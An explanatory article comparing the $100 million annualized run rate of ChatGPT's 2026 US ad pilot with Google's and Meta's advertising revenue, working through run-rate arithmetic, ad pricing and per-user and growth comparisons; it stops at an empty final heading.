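# ChatGPT's $100 million advertising run rate compared with Google's and Meta's advertising revenue

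## How a run rate is worked out, and what Google, Meta and OpenAI earned in 2025

In March 2026, OpenAI said that its pilot of advertising in its chatbot ChatGPT had reached more than $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks. This figure is a run rate, which means OpenAI took what the ads earned over some short period and scaled it up to a year. OpenAI had received far less than $100 million from the ads at that point.

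The obvious comparisons are with Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), which lead the online advertising market. In 2025 Google earned $294.7 billion from ads and Meta earned $196.2 billion. Both figures are booked revenue, which a company records for a period that has ended. OpenAI's total revenue for 2025, another useful comparison, was about $13 billion in its accounts but more than $20 billion by its run rate.

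### Run rate

To work out a run rate, a company picks a recent period, adds up the revenue of that period and stretches it to a year:

annualized run rate = revenue of the period × 365 ÷ number of days in the period

Under the formula, a run rate of $100 million a year equals about $274,000 in revenue a day. A common shortcut is to multiply one month's revenue by twelve, which gives almost the same answer as applying the formula to that month.

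The choice of period matters much more. Take an invented website that begins to sell ads on October 1. It earns $6 million in October, $9 million in November and $15 million in December, and on its best day, in the thick of the Christmas shopping, it earns $1 million. On December 31 the owner can truthfully announce any of these run rates:

| Period chosen | Revenue | Days | Annualized run rate |
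|---|---|---|---|
| October to December | $30 million | 92 | $119 million |
| December | $15 million | 31 | $177 million |
| Best day in December | $1 million | 1 | $365 million |

The website has booked $30 million. The quarter gives the lowest run rate because it includes the weak first weeks of a growing business, so the average is out of date by New Year's Eve. December is closer to the current pace, but it includes Christmas. The owner picked the single day because it was the best one, and no year has 365 days like it. The formula can't be used to predict whether the website will keep growing, in which case it could earn more than $177 million next year, or lose advertisers after the holidays, in which case it could earn less than $119 million.

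In the Fortune article *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) called the run rate an informal measurement and also noted that it can be based on a quarter, a month or even one day. Forlini asked OpenAI how it calculates its run rate, and OpenAI declined to comment. Forlini also warned that leaked figures from highly valued AI startups often rest on non-standard metrics rather than generally accepted accounting practices.

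Booked revenue, by contrast, follows written rules. Alphabet, Google's parent company, describes its rules in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It records revenue from ads meant to get clicks when a user engages with the ad, and from brand ads when the ad appears or a user views it. It counts only money it will probably collect, and it subtracts the credits and cash incentives it gives customers. An outside accounting firm audits the result. A run rate doesn't have to follow these rules or be audited, so a company that gave free credits to attract its first advertisers could include or exclude them, and readers of the announcement could not tell which it had done.

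Large listed companies also use run rates alongside their accounts. Alphabet told shareholders that Google Cloud, its business of renting out computing power and software, ended 2025 with an annual run rate of over $70 billion. Google Cloud's booked revenue for the year was $58.7 billion. The run rate was higher because the business grew by 36% over the year, so its monthly revenue at the end of 2025 was well above the year's average. Quoting the $70 billion as Google Cloud's 2025 revenue would overstate it by about a fifth. Readers can look up both numbers in documents that Alphabet publishes, which they can't do for OpenAI.

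OpenAI's text of March 2026 confusingly gave the ad figure as "ARR", which usually stands for annual recurring revenue, a term from the subscription business. A subscription renews unless the customer cancels it, so it is somewhat reasonable to assume that this month's revenue will recur. But an advertiser who has tried a new format for a month hasn't committed to buying more ads the next month. Reuters used "annualized revenue", a better term for ads, in the report that Slashdot's *OpenAI's US Ad Pilot Exceeds $100 Million In Annualized Revenue* (2026) reproduced in part.

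OpenAI has once explained what its company-wide figure covers. In a June 2025 news report quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, a spokesperson said that annual recurring revenue, then $10 billion, included sales from consumer products, business products and the API (the service through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models). It excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals. The explanation does not specify which days' sales were used to calculate the figure, and for an advertising business only six weeks old, that matters more than which types of sales are included.

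### What Google and Meta booked

Alphabet divides Google's advertising revenue into three lines. "Google Search & other" comes mostly from ads beside search results, with some from Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store. "YouTube ads" covers ads on YouTube, and "Google Network" covers ads that Google places on other companies' websites and apps. Meta reports its advertising revenue as a single line.

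| Advertising revenue, in billions | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search & other | $198.1 | $224.5 | +13% |
| YouTube ads | $36.1 | $40.4 | +12% |
| Google Network | $30.4 | $29.8 | −2% |
| Google, all advertising | $264.6 | $294.7 | +11% |
| Meta, all advertising | $160.6 | $196.2 | +22% |

Search accounts for about 76% of Google's advertising revenue, YouTube for 14% and partner sites for 10%. The Google figures come from the 10-K, and the Meta figures come from unaudited tables in the results that Meta (2026) published on January 28. Results released before the annual report are normally unaudited.

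Meta's advertising revenue grew about twice as fast as Google's in percentage terms in 2025. It also grew more in dollars, by $35.5 billion compared with Google's $30.1 billion.

Google and Meta both publish enough to show where their advertising growth came from. Advertising revenue is the number of ads or clicks multiplied by their average price. On Google's search pages and its other properties, paid clicks rose by 6% and the cost per click, the price an advertiser pays when a user clicks, rose by 7%. Together these increases match the 13% growth in that revenue (1.06 × 1.07 ≈ 1.13). Meta delivered 12% more impressions, or single showings of an ad, at an average price 9% higher, which gives its 22% growth (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22). At both companies, prices rose while the supply of ads grew, which normally happens only when advertisers want more ads.

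Meta depends on advertising much more than Alphabet does. Ads made up 97.6% of Meta's total revenue of $201.0 billion and 73% of Alphabet's $402.8 billion. The rest of Alphabet's revenue came mainly from Google Cloud and from subscriptions, app sales and devices. Comparing ChatGPT's ad revenue with Alphabet's total would therefore overstate the gap in advertising, because the total includes more than $100 billion from other sources. Pichai, in *Q4 earnings call*, put YouTube's annual revenue at more than $60 billion, but that includes subscriptions such as YouTube TV, and ads alone brought in $40.4 billion. All of these figures are worldwide. Customers in the United States, the only country in OpenAI's pilot, accounted for 48% of Alphabet's total revenue.

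A run rate can also be well above a year's revenue in a mature business like Meta's. Meta earned $58.1 billion from ads in the last three months of 2025. The formula turns that into a run rate of about $231 billion, some 18% more than Meta's ad revenue for the whole year. The gap comes partly from real growth and partly from the season, since advertisers spend heavily before Christmas. Meta did not expect that pace to hold. It forecast total revenue of $53.5 billion to $56.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026, down from $59.9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025.

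### Gross revenue and revenue after payments to partners

Google paid $59.9 billion of its $294.7 billion in 2025 advertising revenue, or 20.3%, to other companies for bringing it traffic. Alphabet calls these payments traffic acquisition costs. Some go to distribution partners, such as browser makers, mobile carriers and phone manufacturers, for sending searches to Google. The rest go to the owners of the websites and apps in the Google Network, who receive most of what the ads on their pages earn.

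Suppose, as an invented example, that an advertiser pays $1.00 for an ad on a newspaper's website and Google passes 70 cents of it to the newspaper. Under gross reporting, Google records revenue of $1.00 and a cost of 70 cents. Under net reporting, it records revenue of 30 cents. Its profit before other costs is 30 cents either way, but its reported revenue is more than three times as large under the gross method. Under US accounting rules, a company reports gross if it is the principal in the sale, which roughly means that it controls the ad space before the sale, is responsible to the customer and has some control over the price. It reports net if it is an agent, which only brings buyer and seller together. Alphabet generally treats itself as the principal for network ads, such as the one in this example, and reports them gross. For apps that other developers sell through Google Play, it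 treats itself as an agent and reports only its fee.

Some estimates of the advertising market subtract traffic acquisition costs, which are Google's payments to partners, so that money Google passes on to a newspaper, for example, is not counted as revenue for both companies. Subtracting them reduces Google's 2025 advertising revenue from $295 billion to $234.8 billion, which is 12% more than the equivalent figure for 2024, $209.7 billion. Both 2025 figures are correct, and both are more than two thousand times $100 million, so the choice between them barely affects the comparison with ChatGPT. It matters more when comparing Google with Meta, which sells ads mainly inside its own apps and reports no line for traffic acquisition costs. Google's advertising business is 50% larger than Meta's by gross revenue, but only about 20% larger after the payments to partners.

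### Why the two companies lead

Google and Meta together took in $490.9 billion in advertising revenue in 2025. Burch (2026), in *Artificial Influence*, an analysis for the investment firm Contrary's research arm, attributed the overwhelming majority of ad placements to hyperscalers, the technology giants that run their own vast data centers, but gave no percentage. The plainest reason for the two companies' position is the size of their audience. Meta counted 3.58 billion people using its apps on an average day in December 2025. Google has seven products with two billion users each, and people make trillions of searches on it every year, many of which show what they are about to buy. Software sells the ad space in auctions open to small and large businesses, and Alphabet says its advertising products help millions of companies. In the usual auction, as Burch described it, algorithms acting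 for the advertisers calculate within milliseconds what showing an ad is worth to them. The auctioneer then ranks the bids by price and by quality, meaning how relevant the ad is and how likely the user is to click. The winner typically pays just enough to beat the next bidder. Suppose a florist bids up to $3.00 for a click and has a quality score of 0.8, while a supermarket bids $4.00 with a score of 0.5. If the ranking simply multiplies the two, the florist wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50, the price at which its result would equal the supermarket's. Small advertisers can therefore win these auctions, and each one that joins pushes up the price for the others.

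Advertisers also keep coming back because they can measure their results. A shop that pays for clicks can see how many led to a sale (a "conversion"), compare the revenue with the cost and change its bid the same afternoon. Burch described Google and Meta as "walled gardens", closed systems in which one company controls the data about the audience, the bidding and the delivery of the ad. That company can use the record of past sales to choose who sees which ad next. PPC Land, a trade publication, credited Meta's strong end to 2025 to AI improvements in ad ranking, ad creation tools and campaign automation, which together raised conversions. Better results justify higher bids, which pay for more engineering. A newcomer can't catch up quickly, because the record of sales only builds up as ads run. OpenAI came closest to matching Google and Meta in audience, since it said in March 2026 that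 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

### What OpenAI earned

OpenAI is a private company and does not have to publish accounts, so the most precise figure for its booked revenue comes from leaked audited financial documents. Zitron, a longtime critic of the AI industry's finances, reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. Costs and expenses in 2025 were $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Zitron added that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents.

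Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, a Fortune newsletter of June 17, repeated the numbers but was inclined to reserve judgment because they were leaked and a stock-market listing might soon reveal the final figures. That caution is reasonable for the losses, which depend on complicated accounting, but the revenue figure is better supported. Burch wrote in January, months before the leak, that OpenAI itself gave its 2025 revenue as more than $13 billion.

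The larger number, OpenAI's annualized revenue, also comes from the company. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), a post by its chief financial officer, put the figure at $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cited a more exact figure of $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, from the technology news site The Information.

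OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion is consistent with its year-end run rate of $21.4 billion because its monthly revenue grew during the year. A run rate of $6 billion at the end of 2024 means about $0.5 billion a month, and a run rate of $21.4 billion a year later means about $1.78 billion a month. If revenue grew by the same percentage every month, it grew by about 11% a month, and the twelve months of 2025 add up to $12.8 billion, within about 2% of the leaked $13.07 billion. The same calculation for 2024, when the run rate rose from $2 billion to $6 billion, gives $3.8 billion, compared with $3.7 billion in the leaked accounts.

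The match is close enough to be informative, though only approximate, because real growth is never that smooth and Friar's figures are rounded. If OpenAI had been annualizing its best days, its run rates would have been too high to fit its accounts. For the company as a whole, in those two years, the run rate seems to have been a fair description of revenue in roughly the latest month. The March 2026 ad figure can't be checked this way, because no one outside OpenAI has a booked revenue figure for the pilot to compare it with.

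Annualized revenue is easy to confuse with revenue for the year, and this confusion led to errors in print within days of Friar's post. Knobloch's article for the German technology site Heise, *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue*, reported that OpenAI's annual revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. Friar had given that number as annualized revenue. As a total for the year, it is too high by about half.

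Nearly all of the money came from people and companies paying to use OpenAI's models. Friar's post listed consumer subscriptions, workplace subscriptions and the API, whose customers pay by usage. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* quotes Friar as telling shareholders that the company had entered 2026 "at 60-40", meaning 60% of revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses.

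That consumer revenue came from a small minority of ChatGPT's users. Burch counted around 35 million paying users in January 2026 and some 800 million who paid nothing. Subscriptions cost $8 a month for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro. OpenAI paid for the computing power needed to answer free users' questions, and in 2025 it had no advertising to earn any of that money back.

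## February and March 2026: how the ChatGPT pilot reached a $100 million run rate

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been reluctant to show ads to ChatGPT's free users. In a 2024 talk at Harvard University, he called the mixture of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as "like a last resort for us as a business model". Slashdot recalled the latter remark when OpenAI disclosed its first ad revenue. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) quotes more of his reasoning but misdates the talk to October; Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* (2024) places it on May 1. Altman granted that ads gave the early internet a business model, but thought they set a company's incentives against its users'. The alternative was to let rich people's subscriptions pay for everyone else's free use.

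OpenAI was nevertheless working on ads by late 2025. According to PPC Land, Altman paused that work on December 2 with an internal "code red" order so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT while Google's rival chatbot Gemini gained ground. The pause lasted about six weeks. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo announced a test of ads on the Free and Go tiers in the United States in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI began selling Go to Americans the same day. The more expensive subscriptions stayed free of ads, in keeping with part of Altman's original plan.

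The pilot began on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only logged-in adults would see ads, which appeared below ChatGPT's answers with a "sponsored" label. Someone who asked for recipes might see an ad for a grocery delivery service. OpenAI's software chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's reactions to earlier ads. OpenAI kept ads away from health, mental health and politics, and from accounts it believed belonged to people under 18. It also promised that ads would not influence the answers. Free users could turn the ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

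### What advertisers bought

The first ads cost about $60 per thousand impressions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launches ChatGPT ads at premium TV prices*, which cited The Information. For comparison, The Keyword's *OpenAI sets early ChatGPT ad pricing at about $60 CPM* used data that put Meta's usual price at $10 to $15. OpenAI later confirmed that it sold the first phase of the pilot by the impression, so advertisers paid whether or not anyone clicked.

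Search advertisers usually pay by the click rather than by the impression. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain* cited click rates as low as 0.91% for chatbot ads, against a benchmark of 6.4% for Google search. At a click rate of 0.91%, $60 per thousand impressions works out to about $6.60 a click, compared with 94 cents at 6.4%.

OpenAI also asked advertisers to commit at least $200,000 in advance, a minimum it confirmed to the trade magazine Adweek, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI begins tightly controlled ad test on ChatGPT with US$200,000 minimum buy* (2026). It approached some advertisers with minimums of about $250,000. The minimum seems to have been negotiable, since EMARKETER's *ChatGPT $200K minimums for ad beta signals OpenAI’s push to monetize scale* reported proposals of $100,000 to $250,000. The early advertisers included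 Target, Ford and Adobe, and three of the world's largest ad agencies, WPP, Omnicom and Dentsu, took part for their clients.

Advertisers received very little data for this money. OpenAI told them how many times their ads had appeared and how many clicks they got. Early on, these figures came in a weekly spreadsheet, according to PPC Land. There was no "pixel", a piece of code on a shop's website that reports a purchase back to the company that showed the ad. A meal-kit company that spent $2,400 would learn that it had bought 40,000 impressions and perhaps 364 clicks. It would have to find out for itself whether any of those visitors ordered a meal, which Google and Meta can tell their advertisers.

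Some advertisers found a way around the problem. Digiday's *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves* reports that one agency's client tracked its sales by sending clicks through redirected web addresses, and found the ads nearly as efficient as Google search ads on queries that don't name a brand. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one client. OpenAI barred participants from discussing prices or results in public, so better evidence was hard to get, and most accounts of the pilot come from anonymous agency executives.

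### What OpenAI disclosed on March 26

On March 26, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launch. The spokesperson said that more than 600 advertisers had joined, and that roughly 85% of users were eligible to see ads but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. Nearly 80% of small and medium-sized businesses had signaled interest in ChatGPT ads, according to the spokesperson, although Reuters did not specify which businesses OpenAI had asked. OpenAI planned to open a self-serve tool in April.

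OpenAI updated its web page the same day but did not include any of these numbers. The update mentioned "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low dismissal rates and improving relevance, and named Canada, Australia and New Zealand as the next countries for the pilot. The $100 million figure therefore comes from a spokesperson's statement to the press, with no published calculation to support it.

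News outlets also disagreed about which users the two percentages described. Campaign Asia's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Ads trial surpasses $100 million in six weeks* and The Keyword, which relied on The Information, applied them to users on the tiers that carry ads. Other outlets referred to "users" without specifying a tier.

| Outlet | Eligible to see ads: about 85% of | Shown an ad daily: under 20% of |
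|---|---|---|
| Reuters | "users" | "users" |
| EMARKETER | an estimated 94.7 million US users | the same group |
| The Keyword | US users on Free and Go | the same group |
| Campaign Asia | users on Free and Go | eligible US users on Free and Go |

The percentages must refer to American users, because the pilot covered only the United States. They could cover all American users or only those on Free and Go, but this makes little difference to the 85%. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter* gave worldwide averages for early 2026 of 905 million weekly users and 55 million paying consumers, some of them on Go. Setting aside workplace accounts, at least 94% of users were therefore on Free or Go, and 85% of all users would be about 90% of those on Free or Go. A larger share of users may pay in the United States, which would widen the difference somewhat.

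The 20% is harder to interpret because "users" could mean monthly users or daily users. Many monthly users don't open ChatGPT on a given day, so they can't see an ad that day. A fifth of daily users would be far fewer people than a fifth of monthly users.

### What the figure implies

Other quantities calculated from the run rate are approximate, because the inputs are "more than" $100 million, "more than" 600 advertisers and "about" $60.

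| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $100 million ÷ 365 | $274,000 |
| Revenue per month | $100 million ÷ 12 | $8.3 million |
| Six weeks at the full rate | $274,000 × 42 | $11.5 million |
| Impressions per year | $100 million ÷ $0.06 | 1.7 billion |
| Impressions per day | 1.7 billion ÷ 365 | 4.6 million |
| Spending per advertiser per year | $100 million ÷ 600 | $167,000 |

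OpenAI almost certainly earned less than $11.5 million in the first six weeks, because the ads started slowly. Around February 20, the search intelligence firm Adthena ran more than 500 prompts and found ads in about 0.8% of the answers, PPC Land reported. CNBC cited estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that the number of ads served rose about 600%, or sevenfold, in the first half of March. If daily revenue had climbed in a straight line from zero to the full rate of $274,000, the six weeks would have brought in $5.8 million. If weekly revenue had doubled every week and reached the full rate in the last one, the total would have been $3.8 million. By Sensor Tower's estimates, the number of ads served grew faster than that in early March. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) therefore overstated the revenue at least eightfold when it described the $100 million as money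 OpenAI had "banked".

The impressions offer a rough check on the run rate. If each person who saw an ad saw only one that day, 4.6 million impressions would reach about 5% of EMARKETER's 94.7 million US users. Sensor Tower estimated that by mid-March ads had rolled out to about 5% of ChatGPT's mobile users, up from 1% at the start of the month. The two estimates measure slightly different things and the match is partly luck, but it suggests that a run rate of this size was possible by late March.

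The same check shows that "fewer than 20%" may have meant far fewer. A fifth of 94.7 million is about 19 million people. If each of them saw one ad a day at six cents, the ads would have earned $1.1 million a day, a run rate of about $415 million, or four times what OpenAI announced. Either far fewer than a fifth of American users saw an ad each day, or the percentage referred to a smaller group, or the average price was well under six cents an ad.

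### Why the average advertiser spent so little

The average of $167,000 per advertiser is an annual rate, while the $200,000 minimum applied to a trial that was due to run for 51 days, from February 9 to the end of March. At the average rate, an advertiser would spend about $23,000 in 51 days, or 12% of the minimum.

Slow delivery probably explains most of this gap, because advertisers could not spend money on ads that ChatGPT did not show. Agency sources told CNBC in March that brands which had set aside $200,000 to $250,000 were unlikely to use it all by the end of the month and would get the rest back. One of Digiday's sources had spent $2,500 of a $250,000 commitment in four weeks.

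Advertisers who joined late would also have lowered the average. OpenAI had offered the ads to only "dozens" of advertisers in January, according to The Information, so most of the 600 must have joined later. The advertising technology company Criteo began connecting brands to the pilot on March 2. OpenAI has not said which days it used to calculate the run rate. If it used several weeks, an advertiser whose first ad ran on March 20 would count as one of the 600 but add almost nothing to the total.

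Some advertisers may never have owed the full $200,000. Some proposals were for $100,000. An executive also told Digiday that clients had to be moved in and out of the pilot to free up unspent money, which suggests that several advertisers could share one commitment.

The reports of slow delivery, however, are hard to reconcile with the run rate. A senior agency executive told Digiday that OpenAI could place only about $100 of ads per client per week until roughly mid-April. If that had been true of all 600 advertisers, the pilot would have earned $60,000 a week, or about $3 million a year. A $100 million run rate would require the average advertiser to spend about $3,200 a week.

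Very uneven spending could reconcile the two. Suppose 550 advertisers spent $100 a week each and the other 50 spent about $37,000 each. The total would then match the announced rate, and a commitment of $250,000 would last each of the 50 big spenders almost seven weeks. Digiday's sources were also describing their own clients, who may have fared worse than most. OpenAI might also have annualized a few unusually good days, or counted money that advertisers had committed but not yet spent, though no one has reported either. The Sensor Tower estimates make uneven spending somewhat more likely, since they fit the announced total without any unusual accounting.

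### Room to grow

OpenAI's spokesperson presented the low exposure as good news, because it left considerable room to earn more from existing users. If the share of users who see an ad each day rose from 20% to 85%, with the price and the number of ads per person unchanged, the run rate would rise from $100 million to $425 million. If the share started at 5%, the run rate would rise to $1.7 billion.

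Neither number is realistic, because the 85% includes everyone eligible to see an ad, and many of those people don't open ChatGPT every day. When they do, they may be fixing a spreadsheet or asking about a rash. According to Digiday, OpenAI's system screens out sensitive conversations and then looks for a relevant ad. Many conversations will therefore end without one. We can't tell from the low exposure alone how much of the shortage was OpenAI's choice and how much came from a lack of suitable conversations.

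The speed of the increase in March is better evidence of room for growth. People did not start asking seven times as many questions about things to buy within two weeks, so OpenAI must have been holding ads back, as it told CNBC. The unspent budgets are further evidence, since advertisers had committed money for more ads than ChatGPT was showing.

It is less certain that advertisers would keep buying at a $60 CPM. Some of the money came from funds that brands reserve for experiments, which don't have to earn a return the way a regular search budget does. Scarcity probably also helped hold the price up. PPC Land later reported CPMs as low as $25. At that price, a $100 million run rate requires 4 billion impressions a year, compared with 1.7 billion at $60.

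The other limit is how many ads users will tolerate. According to Campaign Asia, users rated fewer than 7% of the ads "low relevance", and the company saw no loss of trust. But OpenAI took those measurements when more than 80% of users saw no ads on a typical day.

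## The $100 million beside Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's revenue

Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) gives Google's 2025 advertising revenue as $294,691 million. A full year of ChatGPT ads at the March pace would bring in $100 million, which is 0.034% of Google's total, or about one dollar for every $2,950. Meta earned $196,175 million from ads, so the same $100 million is 0.051% of its total, or about one dollar for every $1,960.

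Google earned an average of $33.6 million an hour from ads in 2025, so it took in $100 million in just under three hours. Meta averaged $22.4 million an hour and needed about four and a half hours. ChatGPT's ads were earning about $274,000 a day, an amount Google earned every 29 seconds and Meta every 44 seconds.

### Pace against pace

These first ratios compare OpenAI's run rate in March 2026 with Google's and Meta's ad revenue for all of 2025, and both companies had grown since then. Alphabet (2026) reported on April 29 that Google's ads brought in $77.3 billion from January to March 2026, 15.5% more than a year earlier. Meta (2026) reported $55.0 billion for the same three months. Its ad revenue grew 33% because it showed 19% more ads at an average price 12% higher.

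Multiplying each quarter by four gives an annualized run rate of $309.0 billion for Google and $220.1 billion for Meta. The $100 million is 0.032% of Google's run rate and 0.045% of Meta's, slightly less than before. January to March is a slow season for advertising, but the pilot ran in the same season, so seasonality shouldn't skew the comparison much.

Comparing only booked revenue makes a bigger difference. OpenAI hasn't published booked revenue for the pilot, but adding nine days at the full rate to the straight-line estimate of $5.8 million for the first six weeks gives about $8 million for the quarter. Google's ads earned about 9,400 times as much that quarter, and Meta's about 6,700 times. Measured by run rate, ChatGPT's ad revenue therefore looks about three times as large relative to Google's as it probably was.

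### The United States only

OpenAI showed the ads only to people in the United States, while Google and Meta earn more than half of their revenue elsewhere. Counting only their US revenue roughly doubles ChatGPT's share.

Meta (2026) breaks down ad revenue by users' location in its results slides. Users in the United States and Canada accounted for $23.7 billion in the first quarter, a pace of $94.7 billion a year. ChatGPT's $100 million run rate is 0.106% of that annual figure. Meta does not report the two countries separately, but Canada has about a tenth of their combined population, so the percentage for the United States alone would be a little higher, perhaps 0.12%.

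The quarterly report that Meta (2026) filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission divides revenue by the customer's address instead, and gives a lower figure for the same two countries, $21.3 billion. If a clothing company in Asia buys ads aimed at shoppers in Ohio, the slides count that money under the United States and Canada, while the filing counts it under Asia-Pacific. Meta's Asia-Pacific revenue for the quarter was $15.4 billion by customer address but $10.9 billion by user location. User location is the better basis here because OpenAI restricted the pilot by where the users were.

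Alphabet doesn't report Google's American ad revenue separately. It breaks down revenue by customer address only for all its products together. American customers accounted for $54.0 billion in the first quarter, or 49% of the total. If the same percentage applied to ads, Google earned about $37.9 billion from ads in the United States that quarter, a pace of $152 billion a year. ChatGPT's $100 million run rate would be 0.066% of that annual figure.

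The 49% is an assumption, but Alphabet's other figures limit how wrong it can be. If all of Alphabet's American revenue came from ads, the ad pace would be $216 billion a year. If all of its revenue from cloud computing, subscriptions, devices and smaller businesses came from the United States, American ad revenue would be only $21.2 billion for the quarter, a pace of $85 billion a year. ChatGPT's $100 million is therefore between 0.046% and 0.118% of Google's American ad pace. Both extremes are implausible, so the true figure is probably well inside that range.

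### Search ads only

Google's search ads are the closest product to ChatGPT's, since both appear in response to something a person has just typed. Google's "Search & other" line brought in $60.4 billion in the first quarter, a pace of $241.6 billion a year. The $100 million is 0.041% of that worldwide figure. Applying the same 49% U.S. share gives about $118 billion for the United States, and the $100 million is 0.084% of that.

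An outside figure suggests that this last estimate is roughly right. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade body, put all search advertising in the United States at $114.2 billion in 2025 (PPC Land, 2026). Alphabet earned 48% of its revenue in the United States that year. If the same share applied to Google's search revenue, about $108 billion of it would be American, or 94% of the bureau's total. That leaves suspiciously little for Microsoft's Bing and everyone else. Either the United States accounts for a smaller share of Google's search revenue than of Alphabet's total revenue, or the bureau counts some of Google's ads, such as those in its app store, under another heading. ChatGPT's $100 million run rate is 0.088% of the bureau's total.

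| Advertising revenue used | Google | $100 million as a share | Meta | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, booked in 2025 | $294.7 billion | 0.034% | $196.2 billion | 0.051% |
| Worldwide, January–March 2026 × 4 | $309.0 billion | 0.032% | $220.1 billion | 0.045% |
| United States, same pace | about $152 billion | 0.066% | $94.7 billion (with Canada) | 0.106% |
| Search ads worldwide, same pace | $241.6 billion | 0.041% | – | – |
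| Search ads in the United States, same pace | about $118 billion | 0.084% | – | – |

Google paid its partners $15.2 billion in the first quarter, while OpenAI shows the ads in its own product and probably pays little for traffic. The comparison can also be adjusted for this difference. Subtracting Google's payments at an annual rate lowers its worldwide advertising revenue to $248 billion a year and raises ChatGPT's run rate from 0.032% to 0.040% of Google's.

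This adjustment can also change which of the two companies has more ad revenue. EMARKETER's *Meta to Surpass Google in Digital Ad Revenues for First Time Ever* (2026) estimated Google's net ad revenue for 2025 at $214.1 billion, about $21 billion less than Alphabet's own figures after traffic acquisition costs. The announcement doesn't explain the gap, but EMARKETER may also subtract what YouTube pays video creators. For 2026 it forecast $243.5 billion for Meta and $239.5 billion for Google. If that is right, $100 million is 0.041% of Meta's ad revenue and 0.042% of Google's.

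Restricting the comparison to American search ads multiplies the ratio of ChatGPT's ad revenue to Google's by about two and a half, but none of the adjustments raises it much above 0.1%.

### Revenue per user

Dividing revenue by users adjusts for Google's and Meta's larger audiences. Meta publishes this figure as average revenue per person, which is its apps' quarterly revenue divided by the number of people who use at least one of them on an average day. It was $15.66 in the first quarter of 2026. Ads alone accounted for about $15.40, or $62 a year at that rate.

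OpenAI publishes no equivalent figure and no count of its American users. Dividing the $100 million run rate by EMARKETER's estimate of 94.7 million American users gives $1.06 per user per year. If the true number of users were 50% higher, the result would be 70 cents. Because nobody outside the United States could see the ads, dividing by the 905 million people who used ChatGPT in an average week worldwide gives a meaningless 11 cents.

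Meta's $62 is a worldwide average, and advertisers pay much more to reach Americans than to reach most other people. Meta does not say how many daily users it has in North America, but the United States and Canada have about 380 million people, so its advertising run rate there works out to about $250 per resident. Not every resident uses Meta's apps, so the figure per user must be higher. Meta was therefore earning at least 235 times as much from each North American user as OpenAI was earning from each American one, if EMARKETER's count is about right.

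Counting only the people who saw an ad on a given day may seem fairer. That gives more than $5.28 per person using OpenAI's figure of "fewer than 20%" of users, and about $21 using Sensor Tower's estimate of about 5%.

The $1.06 figure is a better comparison with Meta's than the $21 figure, because it averages the revenue over everyone who uses the product. The people who see ads change from day to day. Someone who saw one on Monday might not see another for weeks, so OpenAI would not earn $21 a year from that person.

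### Growth against growth

ChatGPT's $100 million advertising run rate is small compared with the growth in Google's and Meta's ad revenue, though less so than compared with their total ad revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, Google earned $10.4 billion more from ads than in the same quarter of 2025, and Meta earned $13.6 billion more. Over 90 days, those increases averaged $115 million a day for Google and $151 million a day for Meta. At that rate, the increase alone amounted to $100 million about every 21 hours at Google and every 16 hours at Meta.

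Growth was slower in 2025 as a whole, when the increase in ad revenue over 2024 came to $100 million about every 29 hours at Google and every 25 hours at Meta. Part of Meta's acceleration came from exchange rates, which by its own calculation added $1.7 billion to its ad revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Without them, its increase that quarter would have come to $100 million about every 18 hours.

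These times still compare Google's and Meta's actual revenue with a run rate. A stricter comparison is how much each company's annualized advertising revenue rose during the six weeks in which ChatGPT's rose from zero to $100 million. Google's rose from $267.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $309.0 billion a year later. If growth was even over the year, Google's gained about $4.8 billion every six weeks and Meta's gained $6.3 billion, of which about $2.5 billion came from users in the United States and Canada.

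Google was about 3,100 times as large as ChatGPT's ad business but was adding revenue only about 48 times as fast. For Meta the figures are 2,200 and 63, and for Meta's North American users about 950 and 25. The growth comparison is the most favorable to OpenAI, but it is somewhat suspect because part of the growth in the first six weeks came from showing ads that companies had committed to buy in advance, which OpenAI could not repeat with the same companies.

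There was also no sign in the first quarter that ChatGPT was taking business from Google, though the pilot was too small for this to be strong evidence about competition. Revenue from Google's search ads grew by 19%, compared with 13% in 2025, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the number of searches was at an all-time high. Even if every dollar spent on the pilot had come out of a Google search budget, Google would have lost about $8 million out of $60.4 billion, too little to notice. Revenue from Google's ads on other companies' websites fell by $285 million in the same quarter, nearly three times what ChatGPT's ads would earn in a year at the March rate.

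### OpenAI's own revenue in March 2026

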